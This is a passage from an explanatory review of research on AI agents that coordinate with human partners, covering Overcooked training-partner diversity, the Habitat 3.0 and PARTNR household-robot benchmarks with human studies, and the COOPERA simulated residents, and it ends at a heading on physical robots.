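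The agent acts on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, it holds an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion, and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the nearer pot, because the partner will probably bring the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it is more likely to fill the upper pot to make sure one soup gets made. Zhang and colleagues caution that z seems to capture a partner's general skill rather than its exact intentions.

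### The test with 73 people

Zhang and colleagues compared their agent with agents trained by five other methods: cross-environment cooperation, fictitious co-play, the entropy method, CoMeDi, and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. They randomly assigned each of the 73 participants to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, where the participant played one 200-step game with each type of agent, in random order. For each game, the program drew one of eight agents trained by the method being tested, so the result did not depend on a single lucky training run.

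Across the two kitchens, people scored significantly higher with cross-environment co-play than with any of the other five methods. They also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. People rated seven statements in all, and the other four covered consistency, human-like behaviour, enjoyment and overall coordination. The agents from cross-environment co-play and cross-environment cooperation had not trained in the kitchen where they were tested, but those from the other four methods had.

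The study did not include E3T, which had outscored cross-environment cooperation when paired with people in the same two kitchens, or GAMMA and GOAT, which generate partners from recorded play. It is therefore uncertain how the new agent ranks among the best Overcooked partners, though it clearly improved on the method it was based on. The new agent required 21 billion training steps in total, 3 billion for each of its six training partners and 3 billion for the agent itself, compared with 3 billion for one cross-environment agent.

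The effect of training partners is clearer in the researchers' foraging game, where two players must both go to the same one of two goals. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed as soon as the goals moved. Cross-environment cooperation still worked, but when the partner was also new, it scored only about half as much as cross-environment co-play, because practice with goals all over the grid doesn't teach an agent which one an unfamiliar partner will choose.

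The same kind of disagreement persists in Overcooked, where agents trained in a vast range of kitchens developed different habits in one of the game's most familiar coordination problems. Zhang and colleagues placed their eight self-play agents in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion in hand. Some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others preferred to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one.

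### A less diverse population and a better agent

It would be natural to credit the new agent's success to an unusually varied set of partners. Zhang and colleagues measured this and found the opposite. Their measure starts with the entropy of the population's average behaviour, H(π̄), which Zhao and colleagues had used as a training bonus. To keep random play from counting as diversity, they subtract the average entropy of the individual partners:

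D = H(π̄) − (1/N) Σ_j H(π_j).

N is the number of partners, and π_j is partner j's behaviour in a given state. If half of the partners always turn left and half always turn right, D is ln 2 − 0, or about 0.69. If each partner tosses a coin to decide which way to turn, D is ln 2 − ln 2, or zero. The researchers averaged D over the states that each population visited in self-play.

| Partner population | All five kitchens | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
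|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-environment co-play | 0.299 | 0.245 | 0.334 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.309 | 0.384 | 0.377 |
| Entropy method | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.366 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.456 | 0.493 |

The winning agent had trained with the least diverse population, both overall and in each of the two kitchens where people played. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two most similar partners in their population differed more than the two most similar in any other population (0.089, compared with 0.079 for CoMeDi and 0.005 for the entropy method). This is true only when all five kitchens are taken together. Of the four populations, theirs had the most similar pair in both Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

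The figures show that the method with more diverse partners does not always produce the better agent, but they do not show that diversity is unimportant. The winning agent was trained in varied kitchens, had the prediction task and received more training. Any of these differences could have made up for its less diverse partners. A direct test would change only the partners. Zhang and colleagues expect that more diverse partners would improve their agent further.

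The measure also compares actions, so it can count different routes as diversity even when the difference may not matter. CoMeDi's inventors had raised this objection to such measures. Each population had eight agents, apparently without versions from early or midway through training, although Strouse and colleagues had found that variety in skill helped far more than additional random seeds. The measure also doesn't account for the range of kitchens in which the agent met its partners. A partner that always walks clockwise creates different problems in a narrow loop and in a wide room, so an agent may learn more from meeting it in both than from meeting two partners in one room.

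An agent can train in many kitchens and with many partners without a population of partners trained in advance. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) generate partners during training, using randomness to vary their skill and habits. The training program selects partners according to how much the agent's score with them varies, and can select kitchens at the same time. The method outperformed other methods, with and without partner populations, in both the original game and the generalisation challenge. In a user study, people scored higher with its agents than with agents from existing methods, and found them more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating.

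### What remains of the 2019 explanation

Carroll and colleagues doubted that their human clone helped only by leading the agent into more varied states. Jha and colleagues in effect ran the follow-up experiment proposed in 2019, training a single agent for any kitchen. Their agent trained only with itself, but did better with people than fictitious co-play. Gessler and colleagues had a related result, a recovery in cross-play from adding states. Together, these findings make lack of experience a better explanation of the original failures than Carroll and colleagues believed.

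There is less support for the 2019 hope that varied kitchens would force agents to coordinate as people do. Agents trained in millions of kitchens still differ in which way they walk round the ring, so they have not all learned the same way of coordinating, whether human or not. The foraging game and the hidden recipes of OvercookedV2 also show that wide experience isn't enough when several choices are equally good or when one player knows something the other doesn't. Both situations are common in a home, for example when two people must settle who takes the bathroom or when only one of them knows where the clean towels go.

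No one has shown that the clone's resemblance to people was irrelevant. Neither human study of cross-environment training included an agent trained with a human clone, so there is no comparison between a clone and an equally erratic partner that was not fitted to human play. Liang and colleagues also measured a gain from human recordings in Counter Circuit even when the simulated partners were varied. The agents that Gessler and colleagues trained on extra states have so far played only with each other, so they would be worth testing with people too.

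## Habitat 3.0: a tidying robot tested with 30 people

In most of the Overcooked studies, the agent sees the whole kitchen, but a household robot sees only what is in front of its cameras and shares several rooms with a person who may be out of sight. Puig and colleagues used Habitat 3.0, their simulator of shared homes, to study training partners in this setting. They trained tidying robots with one partner, a few scripted partners or eight learned ones, then tested two of the robots with 30 people.

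The robot trained with a single partner failed in about half of its episodes with a mixed set of simulated partners. It never failed with people, and it reduced the time they needed by a quarter. People noticed what the robot was doing and worked around it, which most of the simulated partners could not do.

### The homes, the robot and the virtual person

The homes come from HSSD-200, a collection of 211 furnished 3D homes. Most of the layouts recreate actual houses, according to *Introducing Habitat 3.0* (2023), an announcement by Meta, where the researchers worked. Puig and colleagues used 59 of the homes. They trained the robots in 37 and kept 10 for the final tests, so every test took place in a home new to the robot.

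The robot is a simulated version of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, with a jointed arm. It receives depth images, which record how far away each visible point is, and is always given the distance and direction of its partner. It gets no information about what the partner is doing or intends to do.

The partner has a virtual human body, which the researchers call a humanoid. It comes in 12 body shapes and repeats one recorded walking cycle as it moves from room to room. It picks things up by blending between stored reaching postures. In these experiments it only walks, picks things up and puts them down.

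In the social rearrangement task, the robot and its partner have to move two objects from open surfaces in a house to particular places on other surfaces. The robot knows the coordinates of both objects and both destinations, so it doesn't have to search or decide where things belong. An episode succeeds if both objects are in place before the time limit. One partner could move both objects, but dividing the work saves a lot of walking.

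The robot's policy has two layers. The upper layer chooses a skill, such as going to the table or picking up the apple, and the lower layer carries it out. Only the upper layer learned from working with partners. In the main simulated tests, the lower layer worked perfectly, following the shortest route on a map of the house and grasping objects instantly. Whenever the robot came within 1.5 metres of its partner, the simulator interrupted the current skill and the upper layer had to choose again.

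The upper layer could also move the robot a little forwards or backwards, or turn it left or right. The robots learned to use these small moves to back out of a corridor and let the humanoid through. When Puig and colleagues removed these moves from one robot, the share of episodes with a collision rose from 17% to 33% with the mixed set of partners. Its success rate also rose, from 72% to 77%, and it finished sooner because it no longer spent time making way. Speed and success rate alone would therefore not have shown that the robot had become worse at avoiding collisions.

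### One partner, scripted partners and learned partners

Puig and colleagues trained six kinds of robot with the same network design, homes and amount of training, varying only their simulated partners. They repeated each training run three times.

In Learn-Single, one robot policy and one humanoid policy learned together from the start. This is close to self-play because each policy adapts only to the other, but the two policies are separate and control different bodies.

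The four Plan-Pop robots trained with humanoids that followed a scripted plan. In Plan-Pop 1, the humanoid always moved the same object. Plan-Pop 2 had two humanoids, one for each object. Plan-Pop 3 added a humanoid that moved both objects, and Plan-Pop 4 added one that stood still.

Learn-Pop trained the robot with eight humanoid policies that had different random starting weights. In each episode, the robot worked with one of them, and both learned from the result.

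The mixed test population had ten partners. Three came from Learn-Single's training and three from Learn-Pop's. The other four were scripted: one moved both objects, two moved one object each, and one stood still.

Besides success, the researchers measured relative efficiency, which compares the humanoid working alone with the pair:

relative efficiency = steps needed alone / steps needed together.

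Efficiency is 200% when the pair needs half as many steps as the partner would alone, and below 100% when the robot slows its partner down. The formula printed in the paper instead divides the steps needed alone by either the pair's steps or the time limit, whichever is larger. Since a pair can't exceed the time limit, the divisor would always be the limit, and working faster would never change the result. The researchers probably meant whichever is smaller, which fits their example of 200%.

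| Robot | Success with training partners | Success with the mixed test population | Efficiency with the mixed test population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-Single | 98.5% | 50.9% | 106% |
| Plan-Pop 1 | 91.2% | 50.4% | 110% |
| Plan-Pop 2 | 66.9% | 70.2% | 102% |
| Plan-Pop 3 | 77.8% | 71.8% | 102% |
| Plan-Pop 4 | 72.4% | 71.3% | 104% |
| Learn-Pop | 92.2% | 48.5% | 100% |

The robots that did best with their training partners did worst with the mixed population. Learn-Single had learned to fetch one object and leave the other to the humanoid. This works almost perfectly with a partner that has learned to fetch the other object. If the partner goes for the same object as the robot, nobody moves the other one, and the episode runs out of time.

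The two robots trained with a single partner succeeded in 50.9% and 50.4% of episodes, close to the 50% expected from a rough count. Eight of the ten test partners mostly move one particular object, so a robot that always fetches the same object should succeed with about four of them. It should also succeed with the partner that moves both objects and fail with the one that stands still, which makes about five out of ten. For Plan-Pop 1, the results with individual partners were close to either 0% or 100%.

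Who fetches which object is a convention. Adding one training partner with the opposite habit, in Plan-Pop 2, raised success with the mixed population by 20 percentage points. Adding partners that moved both objects or neither had almost no effect. Gessler and colleagues had traced most failures in Overcooked to unfamiliar states, but here incompatible conventions seem to have mattered more. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the additional partner also exposed the robot to homes where the object the robot usually fetched was already gone.

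The robots trained with several scripted partners learned much more slowly than Learn-Single and Plan-Pop 1. Plan-Pop 3 failed in 22% of episodes even with partners it had trained with, so some of its failures in the mixed test probably reflect incomplete training. It also saved its partners very little time on average, almost the same as Learn-Single. Plan-Pop 3 gave most partners a small gain, while Learn-Single made some much faster and others slower.

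### Why eight random starts gave so little variety

Strouse and colleagues had produced usefully varied partners in Overcooked by training them from different random seeds. Learn-Pop also relied on random starting weights, yet its robot did no better with the mixed population than one that had trained with a single partner. Puig and colleagues attribute this to low diversity among the eight humanoids. Training them jointly with one robot probably contributed. Once the robot tends to fetch the first object, each humanoid gets more reward by fetching the second, so all eight tend to learn the same habit.

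*Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (Szot, Jain and colleagues, 2023) offers more direct evidence from an earlier version of the task, with two wheeled Fetch robots instead of a robot and a humanoid. The robots tidied two objects, set a table or put groceries away in a simulated apartment. The researchers trained populations of eight partners in several ways, then trained a new robot with each population and recorded which parts of the job it did.

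The new robot trained with a population of partners that had started from random weights and learned together. When it worked with those partners, it typically fetched only the first object, so nearly all of them must have preferred the second. The robot kept its preference with unfamiliar partners and did badly with any that shared it. Similarly, when setting the table, most partners in such a population always reached for the bowl and left the fruit.

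Szot and colleagues propose a method called Behavior Diversity Play, which rewards partners for behaving recognisably differently. A single network plays all eight partners, and a number z from 1 to 8 tells it which one to be. Another network, the discriminator, looks at a partner's positions and actions over the last 40 steps and estimates which z produced them. Training maximises

J(π_z₁, π_z₂) + α · E[ ln q(z | τ) + H(a | o, z) ].

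J is the pair's expected reward, and α sets the weight of the bonus. q(z | τ) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the partner's correct number z, given the behaviour τ. If all eight partners behave alike, the discriminator can only guess, and ln q is ln(1/8), or −2.08. If it assigns 90% probability to the correct number, ln q rises to −0.11, so distinct behaviour increases the bonus. H is the entropy of the partner's actions a, given its observations o and its number z, and it rewards each partner for trying a range of actions.

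In the tidying task, a robot trained with these partners succeeded with unfamiliar ones in 66.7% of episodes, compared with 56.9% for a robot trained with the population that had learned together from random starts. For setting the table, the figures were 46.4% and 30.3%. Without the discriminator, success at setting the table fell to 22.9% with unfamiliar partners, although it was 77.2% with the training partners. As with Learn-Single, a high score in training did not show that the robot could work with other partners.

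The size of the advantage depends on the comparison. A method that rewards partners for differing in their actions reached 63.6% in tidying, three points less. Fictitious co-play reached 34.1%, but it succeeded in 12% of episodes with its own training partners. That robot had apparently barely learned to tidy, so its result is weak evidence of how fictitious co-play would perform with enough training.

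Scripted partners were the hardest to work with. In tidying, the robot trained by Behavior Diversity Play succeeded in 74.1% of episodes with learned partners and 46.9% with scripted ones. The scripted partners followed a fixed plan and did not try to avoid collisions, whereas a person would normally step aside. A collision ended the episode as a failure.

Puig and colleagues did not include Behavior Diversity Play in their comparison. They wrote the differences between partners by hand, which is practical when there are only two objects and four ways of dividing them. Nobody could list every way of dividing the work for a kitchen full of dishes. The scripted partners differ only in which objects they move, and the researchers suggest varying other traits, such as walking speed.

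### The test with 30 people

For the human study, Puig and colleagues chose Learn-Single and Plan-Pop 3. The 30 participants controlled the humanoid with a mouse and keyboard after a short practice session. On-screen markers showed them the direction of the objects. Each person completed ten episodes alone, ten with Learn-Single and ten with Plan-Pop 3, for a total of 900 episodes.

People became faster as they got used to the controls, so the researchers balanced the order of the three conditions and did not ask anyone to repeat the same episode with and without a robot. They used a statistical model to estimate the average number of steps in each condition, allowing for differences between people and between homes.

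People needed an estimated 1,253 steps working alone, 937 with Learn-Single and 1,015 with Plan-Pop 3. The robots therefore saved 25% and 19% of the steps, giving relative efficiencies (solo steps divided by steps with the robot) of 134% and 123%. Both improvements over working alone were statistically significant (p < .0001). The 78-step difference between the robots just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .053), so Learn-Single may be faster with people, but the study doesn't establish it.

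Every episode succeeded. Puig and colleagues observed that people inferred which object the robot was going for, then changed their plans or moved out of its way. A robot that always fetches the same object is a poor partner for a simulated humanoid with the same fixed habit, but a person only has to notice the habit and take the other object.

Learn-Single saved at least as much time as Plan-Pop 3, although it moved only 36% of the objects and Plan-Pop 3 moved 44%. With two objects per episode, 36% is an average of 0.72 objects. If Learn-Single never moved more than one, it moved nothing in about 28% of episodes, perhaps because the person had reached its object first. Its consistency may have compensated for moving fewer objects, since a robot that adapts can change its plan just as the person is adapting to it. The researchers did not test this explanation.

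The robot collided with the person in 12% of episodes with Learn-Single and 13% with Plan-Pop 3. The confidence intervals run from about 8% to 20%, so the study does not show a difference between the two. At these rates, a person who tidied two things with the robot every evening would be hit about once a week. A collision ended the episode during training, but in the human study episodes with collisions still counted as successes, so a robot could have a 100% success rate and still bump into people.

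The time saved in the simulator may also exceed what people would gain at home. Participants steered a virtual body with a keyboard, which is slower and more awkward than walking across a room, while the robot probably had the perfect skills from the main simulated tests. When Puig and colleagues replaced these with learned skills that relied on the robot's own sensors, Plan-Pop 3's success rate fell from 78% to about 41% with its training partners and from 72% to 21% with the mixed population. Its efficiency with the mixed population was 76%, so on average the humanoid would have finished sooner alone.

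That robot moved only 12% of the objects, far less than either robot moved when working with people. The researchers had trained its upper layer with perfect skills, so it had never experienced a missed grasp or a blocked route. They expect that training with the imperfect skills would help. Until then, the study with people is mainly evidence about dividing the work, and it does not show that a physical Spot could do its half.

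### Whether the simulated test predicted the result

Puig and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated partners can indicate the order in which robots will rank with real people. Their results for the two robots allow a comparison on four measures:

| Measure | Mixed population: Learn-Single | Mixed population: Plan-Pop 3 | People: Learn-Single | People: Plan-Pop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50.9% | 71.8% | 100% | 100% |
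| Relative efficiency | 106% | 102% | 134% | 123% |
| Share of objects moved by the robot | 45% | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Episodes with a collision | 25% | 17% | 12% | 13% |

The robot's share of the work supports the claim best. Plan-Pop 3 moved a larger share of the objects than Learn-Single, by eight percentage points both with simulated partners and with people. With people, the confidence intervals of the two shares don't overlap. Both shares were nine points higher with simulated partners than with people, so the simulation predicted the difference between them well but the shares themselves less well.

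The robots also ranked in the same order on efficiency with people, but this is weak evidence. With the mixed population, Learn-Single led by four points, but its efficiency had a standard deviation of 34 points across partners. With people, the difference was not significant. Two robots can rank in only two ways, so a test with no predictive value would still get the order right half the time.

The simulated test was misleading about success. Plan-Pop 3 led by 21 points in simulation, but there was no gap with people. In simulation, success depended on whether the robot would do what a stubborn partner left undone. In the human study, success could hardly have distinguished the robots, because every participant was able to move both objects alone and had agreed to complete the task.

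The gap between Learn-Single and Plan-Pop 3 in simulation might reappear with people who can't make up for the robot's habits. For example, someone who has to leave after carrying one plate behaves much like a scripted partner that stops after one object. Learn-Single might then leave the second object where it is, whereas Plan-Pop 3 has practised fetching either one. The human study did not include this situation.

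The difference in collisions disappeared as well. With the mixed population, Learn-Single collided in 25% of episodes and Plan-Pop 3 in 17%, but with people the rates were practically the same. All the robots collided less with scripted humanoids than with learned ones. Scripted humanoids stop when their part is done, while learned humanoids keep wandering because nothing in their reward discourages it. Some of the simulated collisions therefore came from this wandering, which people tidying a room are unlikely to do.

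A developer using the simulated test to choose one robot would have had to decide which measure to trust, because success and collisions favoured Plan-Pop 3, while efficiency slightly favoured Learn-Single. Plan-Pop 1 was the most efficient of all six robots, even though it left half of its episodes unfinished. Puig and colleagues did not test Plan-Pop 1 or Learn-Pop with people, so it is unknown whether the order would hold for more than two robots. They also acknowledge that their simulated partners do not capture how people and robots react to each other.

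### Later work

Nobody seems to have tested the same task with people since, though researchers still refer to Habitat 3.0. *Audio-Visual Rearrangement* (2026), for instance, cites it for human-robot collaboration in tidying. *PARTNR* (2024) uses the simulator and modified versions of its homes for a wider range of household tasks.

Meta said in 2023 that it would next work on moving the trained models to physical robots. The closest study with a physical robot so far, *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), uses a different method and different tasks. In it, 18 people worked with a Tiago robot across a coffee table in a mock apartment, and either the person or the robot could start a conversation about who should do the next step.

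## PARTNR: household robots run by language models, tested with real people

In the Habitat 3.0 study, the robot always knew which two objects to move and where to put them. People at home usually give vaguer instructions, such as "let's clear the table", and the robot has to work out what that involves and how much of it to leave to the person. Researchers at Meta built *PARTNR*, a standard set of test tasks in the same simulator, to study robots that receive such instructions. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, decides what the robot does. In most of the tests, another language model plays the person.

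The researchers also tested two of their robots with real people. On one set of 1,000 tasks, people took longer with either robot than alone. On a second set, one of the robots saved them time.

### The tasks

*PARTNR* has 100,000 tasks in 60 simulated houses. Each task consists of an instruction in everyday English and a short program that checks the result. There are four types:

- In constraint-free tasks, either agent can do any part in any way, for example when they move all the dirty plates to the sink.
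- Spatial tasks also specify how objects should be arranged, such as putting books next to each other on a shelf.
- Temporal tasks have a fixed order, such as taking the candles off the dining table before bringing the plates.
- Heterogeneous tasks include something that only the person can do. If the dishes need washing before they go on the shelves, the robot can carry them but not wash them.

A single task can be spatial, temporal and heterogeneous at once.

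A language model wrote most of the instructions. It received a list of a house's rooms, furniture and objects and proposed tasks, and the simulator rejected impossible ones, such as clearing the living room in a house without one. People corrected 1,000 of these tasks by hand, and the model then adapted them to other houses. The researchers estimate that about 83% of the tasks produced this way were correct. People therefore checked all the tasks reserved for testing, and the researchers dropped any that nobody could solve in six attempts.

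### How a language model runs the robot

The robot's policy has the same two layers as in the Habitat 3.0 study, but here a language model chooses the next skill, such as exploring a room or picking up an object. Before each choice, the model receives the instruction, a list of rooms and furniture, the objects found so far, and a record of earlier actions. It writes a line of reasoning and then one command.

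Suppose the instruction is to take a glass and a bowl to the kitchen and wash them. The model might first tell the robot to explore the living room. If the robot finds the glass there, the model can tell it to pick up the glass, then go to the kitchen, then put the glass down. After each skill, the model receives a message about whether it worked and chooses again. The software allows only valid commands about objects the robot knows of.

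The simulated person works the same way, but can also clean, fill, pour and switch things on or off. In the basic version, one copy of the language model Llama 3.1 controls the robot and another controls the person. The model has 70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Neither copy is told what the other intends. This resembles self-play, because one model plays both parts, although the two copies weren't trained together. They may still share habits, such as going for the same object first.

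The 70-billion-parameter model took an average of 4.55 seconds to choose a skill. To get a faster planner, the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which means they trained it further on examples of the task. To make the examples, they ran the large model with a simulated person on training tasks and kept 1,226 successful episodes. They split these into the robot's individual choices and discarded failed actions, which left 15,889 examples. Each example paired a situation with the skill the large model had chosen, but left out its reasoning.

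The small model was trained by behaviour cloning, imitating a language model instead of a recorded person. It chose a skill in 0.53 seconds, 8.6 times as fast as the model it imitated. All its training examples came from work with a simulated partner, so real people were the first unfamiliar kind of partner it worked with.

### Two simulated agents were slower than one

The researchers compared three arrangements on the validation set's 1,000 tasks, which take place in houses that do not appear in the training tasks. The agents knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects, and their low-level skills worked perfectly.

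| Arrangement | Average steps | Success | Needless moves of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 2,519 | 73% | 5% |
| Two agents, one model directing both | 2,298 | 74% | 4% |
| Two agents, each with its own model | 3,295 | 73% | 21% |

Two separately controlled agents took 31% more steps than one agent alone. They moved objects unrelated to the task, repeated each other's work, and sometimes undid it. When a single model directed both agents, they took 9% fewer steps than one agent alone.

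Even when the agents knew every object's location from the start, two separately controlled agents needed 1,916 steps, compared with 1,590 for one agent, so searching for objects was only part of the problem. The robot did about 60% of the work in successful episodes, so the simulated person had less to do, but the job took longer.

Other failures had little to do with teamwork. The separately controlled pair succeeded in 82% of constraint-free tasks but only 60% of temporal ones. A single agent showed a similar drop, from 85% to 58%. Imperfect skills reduced performance more. With learned skills instead of perfect ones, the pair's success rate fell to 57% and its average time nearly doubled to 6,495 steps. When the agents also had to recognise objects from their own camera images, they succeeded in 30% of tasks.

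### The tests with 129 people

In *PARTNR*'s human tests, 129 non-expert participants controlled the human figure through a web browser. They did the tasks alone, with a second participant controlling the robot, or with a robot run by one of the two language models. The "prompted" model in the table is the large one, which received instructions but no extra training.

| Who did the validation tasks | Average steps | Compared with one person | Success | Robot's share of the work |
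|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3,047 | 1.00 | 93% | – |
| Two people | 2,370 | 0.78 | 93% | 59% |
| A person and the prompted model | 4,268 | 1.40 | 91% | 16% |
| A person and the fine-tuned model | 3,443 | 1.13 | 92% | 26% |

Two people finished 22% sooner than one, so sharing the work could save time. However, a person working with the prompted model took 40% longer than a person working alone and 1.8 times as long as two people. With the fine-tuned model, a person took 13% longer than one working alone and 1.45 times as long as two people.

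The robots did do some of the work. Someone who can read a newspaper while the robot fetches a quarter of the dishes may not mind that the job takes 13% longer, but the participants had instructions to work efficiently.

If people had ignored the robot, they should have finished in about the time they needed alone, so its presence must have slowed them down somehow. Needless work does not seem to be the main reason. It made up 12% to 13% of the work with the robots and 9% for a person alone, but 15% for two people, who were the fastest. The prompted robot also delayed the start. The robot and its human partner picked up their first object after 2,624 steps on average, compared with 2,459 for a person alone and 1,762 for two people.

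Participants' success rates look better than they would with a single attempt, because people could try a task up to three times, with an explanation of what had gone wrong, and the researchers kept the successful try. The researchers had also removed tasks that people could not solve. The paper contrasts people's 93% with the 30% achieved by language models that relied on learned skills and their own cameras. The 73% that models achieved with perfect skills is a fairer comparison of how well people and models plan, though the models had only one try.

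### Why response speed mattered

With a simulated partner, the fine-tuned model took only 66 fewer steps (2%) than the prompted one, even though it chose skills 8.6 times as fast. The simulator's clock apparently paused while the models were computing. With people, the fine-tuned model took 824 fewer steps (19%).

People keep moving while the robot decides what to do, so by the time it sets off for a glass, the person may have already put it in the sink. In the simulated tests, the prompted model made about 15 choices per task at 4.55 seconds each, or more than a minute of computing. The fine-tuned model made about 13 choices and took about seven seconds in total. People usually spent three to five minutes on a task, so a minute of waiting would be a large part of it. The delay in the human tests may have been shorter, because the prompted model ran on more processors there.

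The case for speed is stronger on a test set of 1,000 other tasks. With a simulated partner, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 51% of these tasks and the prompted model in 63%. With people, both succeeded in 87%, but the fine-tuned model took 3,403 steps and the prompted model took 4,080. The researchers conclude that fast responses matter more with people than the planner's own success rate. The two planners also differ in which skills they choose, so confirming this would require slowing the fine-tuned model down artificially.

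### What the simulated person got right and wrong

On the test set, one person alone needed 3,938 steps, and people working with the fine-tuned robot needed 14% fewer. *PARTNR* reports that the robots slowed people down on both sets, but its own test results contradict this. The difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers describe the test tasks as more difficult, and help may be more useful on longer tasks. But people with the fine-tuned robot took about as long on both sets, and only people working alone took much longer on the test set. Differences in practice or skill between the participants could also have contributed.

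The next table shows the number of steps a pair needed divided by the number one agent or person needed alone. Values above 1 mean the robot slowed its partner down.

| Robot's planner | Validation tasks, simulated partner | Validation tasks, people | Test tasks, simulated partner | Test tasks, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 1.04 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.31 | 0.86 |

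The tests with simulated partners correctly predicted that both robots would slow people down on the validation tasks. They also predicted a clear slowdown on the test tasks, but with real people the prompted robot made no clear difference there and the fine-tuned one helped. On both sets of tasks, the fine-tuned robot had a large advantage over the prompted one with real people, which the simulated tests did not predict.

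Testing with the simulated partner also overestimated the robot's share of the work. The simulated partner left the prompted robot about 60% of the validation tasks, while people left it 16%.

Real people and the simulated partner differed most in how they recovered from the robot's mistakes. If the robot puts a cup on the wrong table, a person can move it to the right one. The researchers report that people adapted to the robot's errors in this way, but the language model playing the person could not. This helps explain why success rose from 73% with the simulated partner to 91% with people, although the repeated attempts must account for some of the increase. People also made up for the robots' fixed habits in the Habitat 3.0 study, but there they still finished sooner than they would have alone.

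### Newer language models

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Li, Hamilton and colleagues (*Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models*, 2025) ran the benchmark with two OpenAI models. When each agent had its own planner and had to search for objects, o3-mini, which works through a problem before it answers, had a success rate of 77% and needed 4,977 steps, compared with 73% and 5,375 steps for GPT-4o. The number of steps varied too much between episodes for these runs, limited to ten hours each, to show which model was faster.

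More recent models succeed more often. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested four models on the 1,000 validation tasks. Their test was stricter than the original benchmark because the robot no longer received the simulated person's observations. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still succeeded in 80% of tasks and DeepSeek V3.2 in 82%, compared with 76% for the large Llama model.

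The agents cooperated better when each could see what the other was doing while they were in the same room. For DeepSeek, this reduced needless effort from 38% to 28%. When the agents also exchanged what they knew about the objects, the average time fell from 3,857 steps to 2,794. That is still more than the 2,519 steps a single Llama agent needed in the original benchmark, but a fair comparison would require DeepSeek working alone.

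Szlatincsán and colleagues also asked each model to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. This lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. When DeepSeek had no information about its partner, for example, predicting lowered its success rate from 82% to 75%. The researchers suspect that agents acted on wrong guesses, for instance by leaving a plate because they expected the other agent to fetch it. Carroll and colleagues had seen a planner fail in Overcooked when it relied on an imperfect clone's predictions.

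On average, the robot did more than half of the subtasks but finished first, leaving the simulated person to keep working. This is probably partly because only the person can wash or fill things, and those subtasks often come last. Szlatincsán and colleagues warn that a robot built to do as many subtasks as possible could still leave a real person to finish alone.

Letting the agents talk has had mixed results. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) let the two language models message each other. Across three models, messages reduced how often both agents chose the same action on the same object by 41 to 93 percentage points, but the agents completed fewer tasks than silent ones. *LLawCo* (2026) also adds messages to the benchmark and fine-tunes the models that control the agents.

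These later experiments paired language models with one another. The higher scores show progress in planning, but not that a newer model would save a person time. The fine-tuned Llama model had been the better partner for people even though it planned less well on the test set.

### Simulated residents with habits

The simulated person in *PARTNR* has a task but no personality or daily routine. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same simulator to create residents who differ from each other and whom a robot can get to know over several days. A smaller Llama 3.1 model plays each resident, based on a written profile of their job, preferences, habits and personality. Every hour from 9 a.m., the resident chooses something to do, such as cleaning the living room, and breaks it into smaller tasks.

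The robot watches the resident do the first task, then guesses how to help with the rest. If the resident brings a plate to the dinner table, for example, the robot might propose bringing a glass. When the day ends, the robot receives feedback and updates its description of the resident and the networks it uses to decide which tasks to propose. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when it proposes unwanted tasks or misses wanted ones.

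Ma and colleagues tested the robot with real people in two ways. In the first test, six people recorded what they intended to do over five days, and a language model turned these intentions into tasks in the simulated homes. In the second, six people took the resident's place in the simulation, typing their responses and choosing objects and movements from lists. The table gives the robot's average score on the final day.

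| Who supplied the resident's behaviour | One resident, one home | One resident, five homes | Three residents, one home | Three residents, three homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.505 | 0.465 | 0.439 | 0.344 |
| Recorded routines of real people | 0.498 | 0.471 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Real people typing | 0.488 | 0.467 | 0.431 | 0.349 |

The scores for simulated and real residents are close, which suggests that simulated residents can be useful for testing whether a robot guesses what someone wants. But each test had only six people, so the agreement may not extend to a wider population. The tests were also still partly simulated, because a language model divided the recorded routines into tasks and the people who typed had to choose from lists. Nobody had to steer a body around the robot or wait for it, so the scores do not measure the delays that people experienced in *PARTNR*.

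In another study, 25 people read a resident's profile and picked which of three descriptions of a day matched it. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The residents' personalities were therefore recognisable, but this doesn't show that they were realistic.

The robot also had more trouble with new residents than with new homes. After working with one resident in four homes, it scored 0.465 in a fifth, compared with 0.269 without that experience. After working with three residents, it scored 0.343 with a fourth, compared with 0.258 without that experience. Much of what it learned about one resident evidently helped little with the next.

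Some of the robot's success may also come from using a model from the same family as the resident's. When Ma and colleagues gave the robot a model from a different family, its score fell in all four settings, including from 0.439 to 0.362 with three residents in one home. The replacement was also smaller, so the drop does not prove that sharing a model family had helped.

Ma and colleagues did not put a physical robot in anyone's home. They cite ethics, safety and the cost of having a person and a robot share a household for several days.

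## Physical robots: table tennis, handovers and dressing

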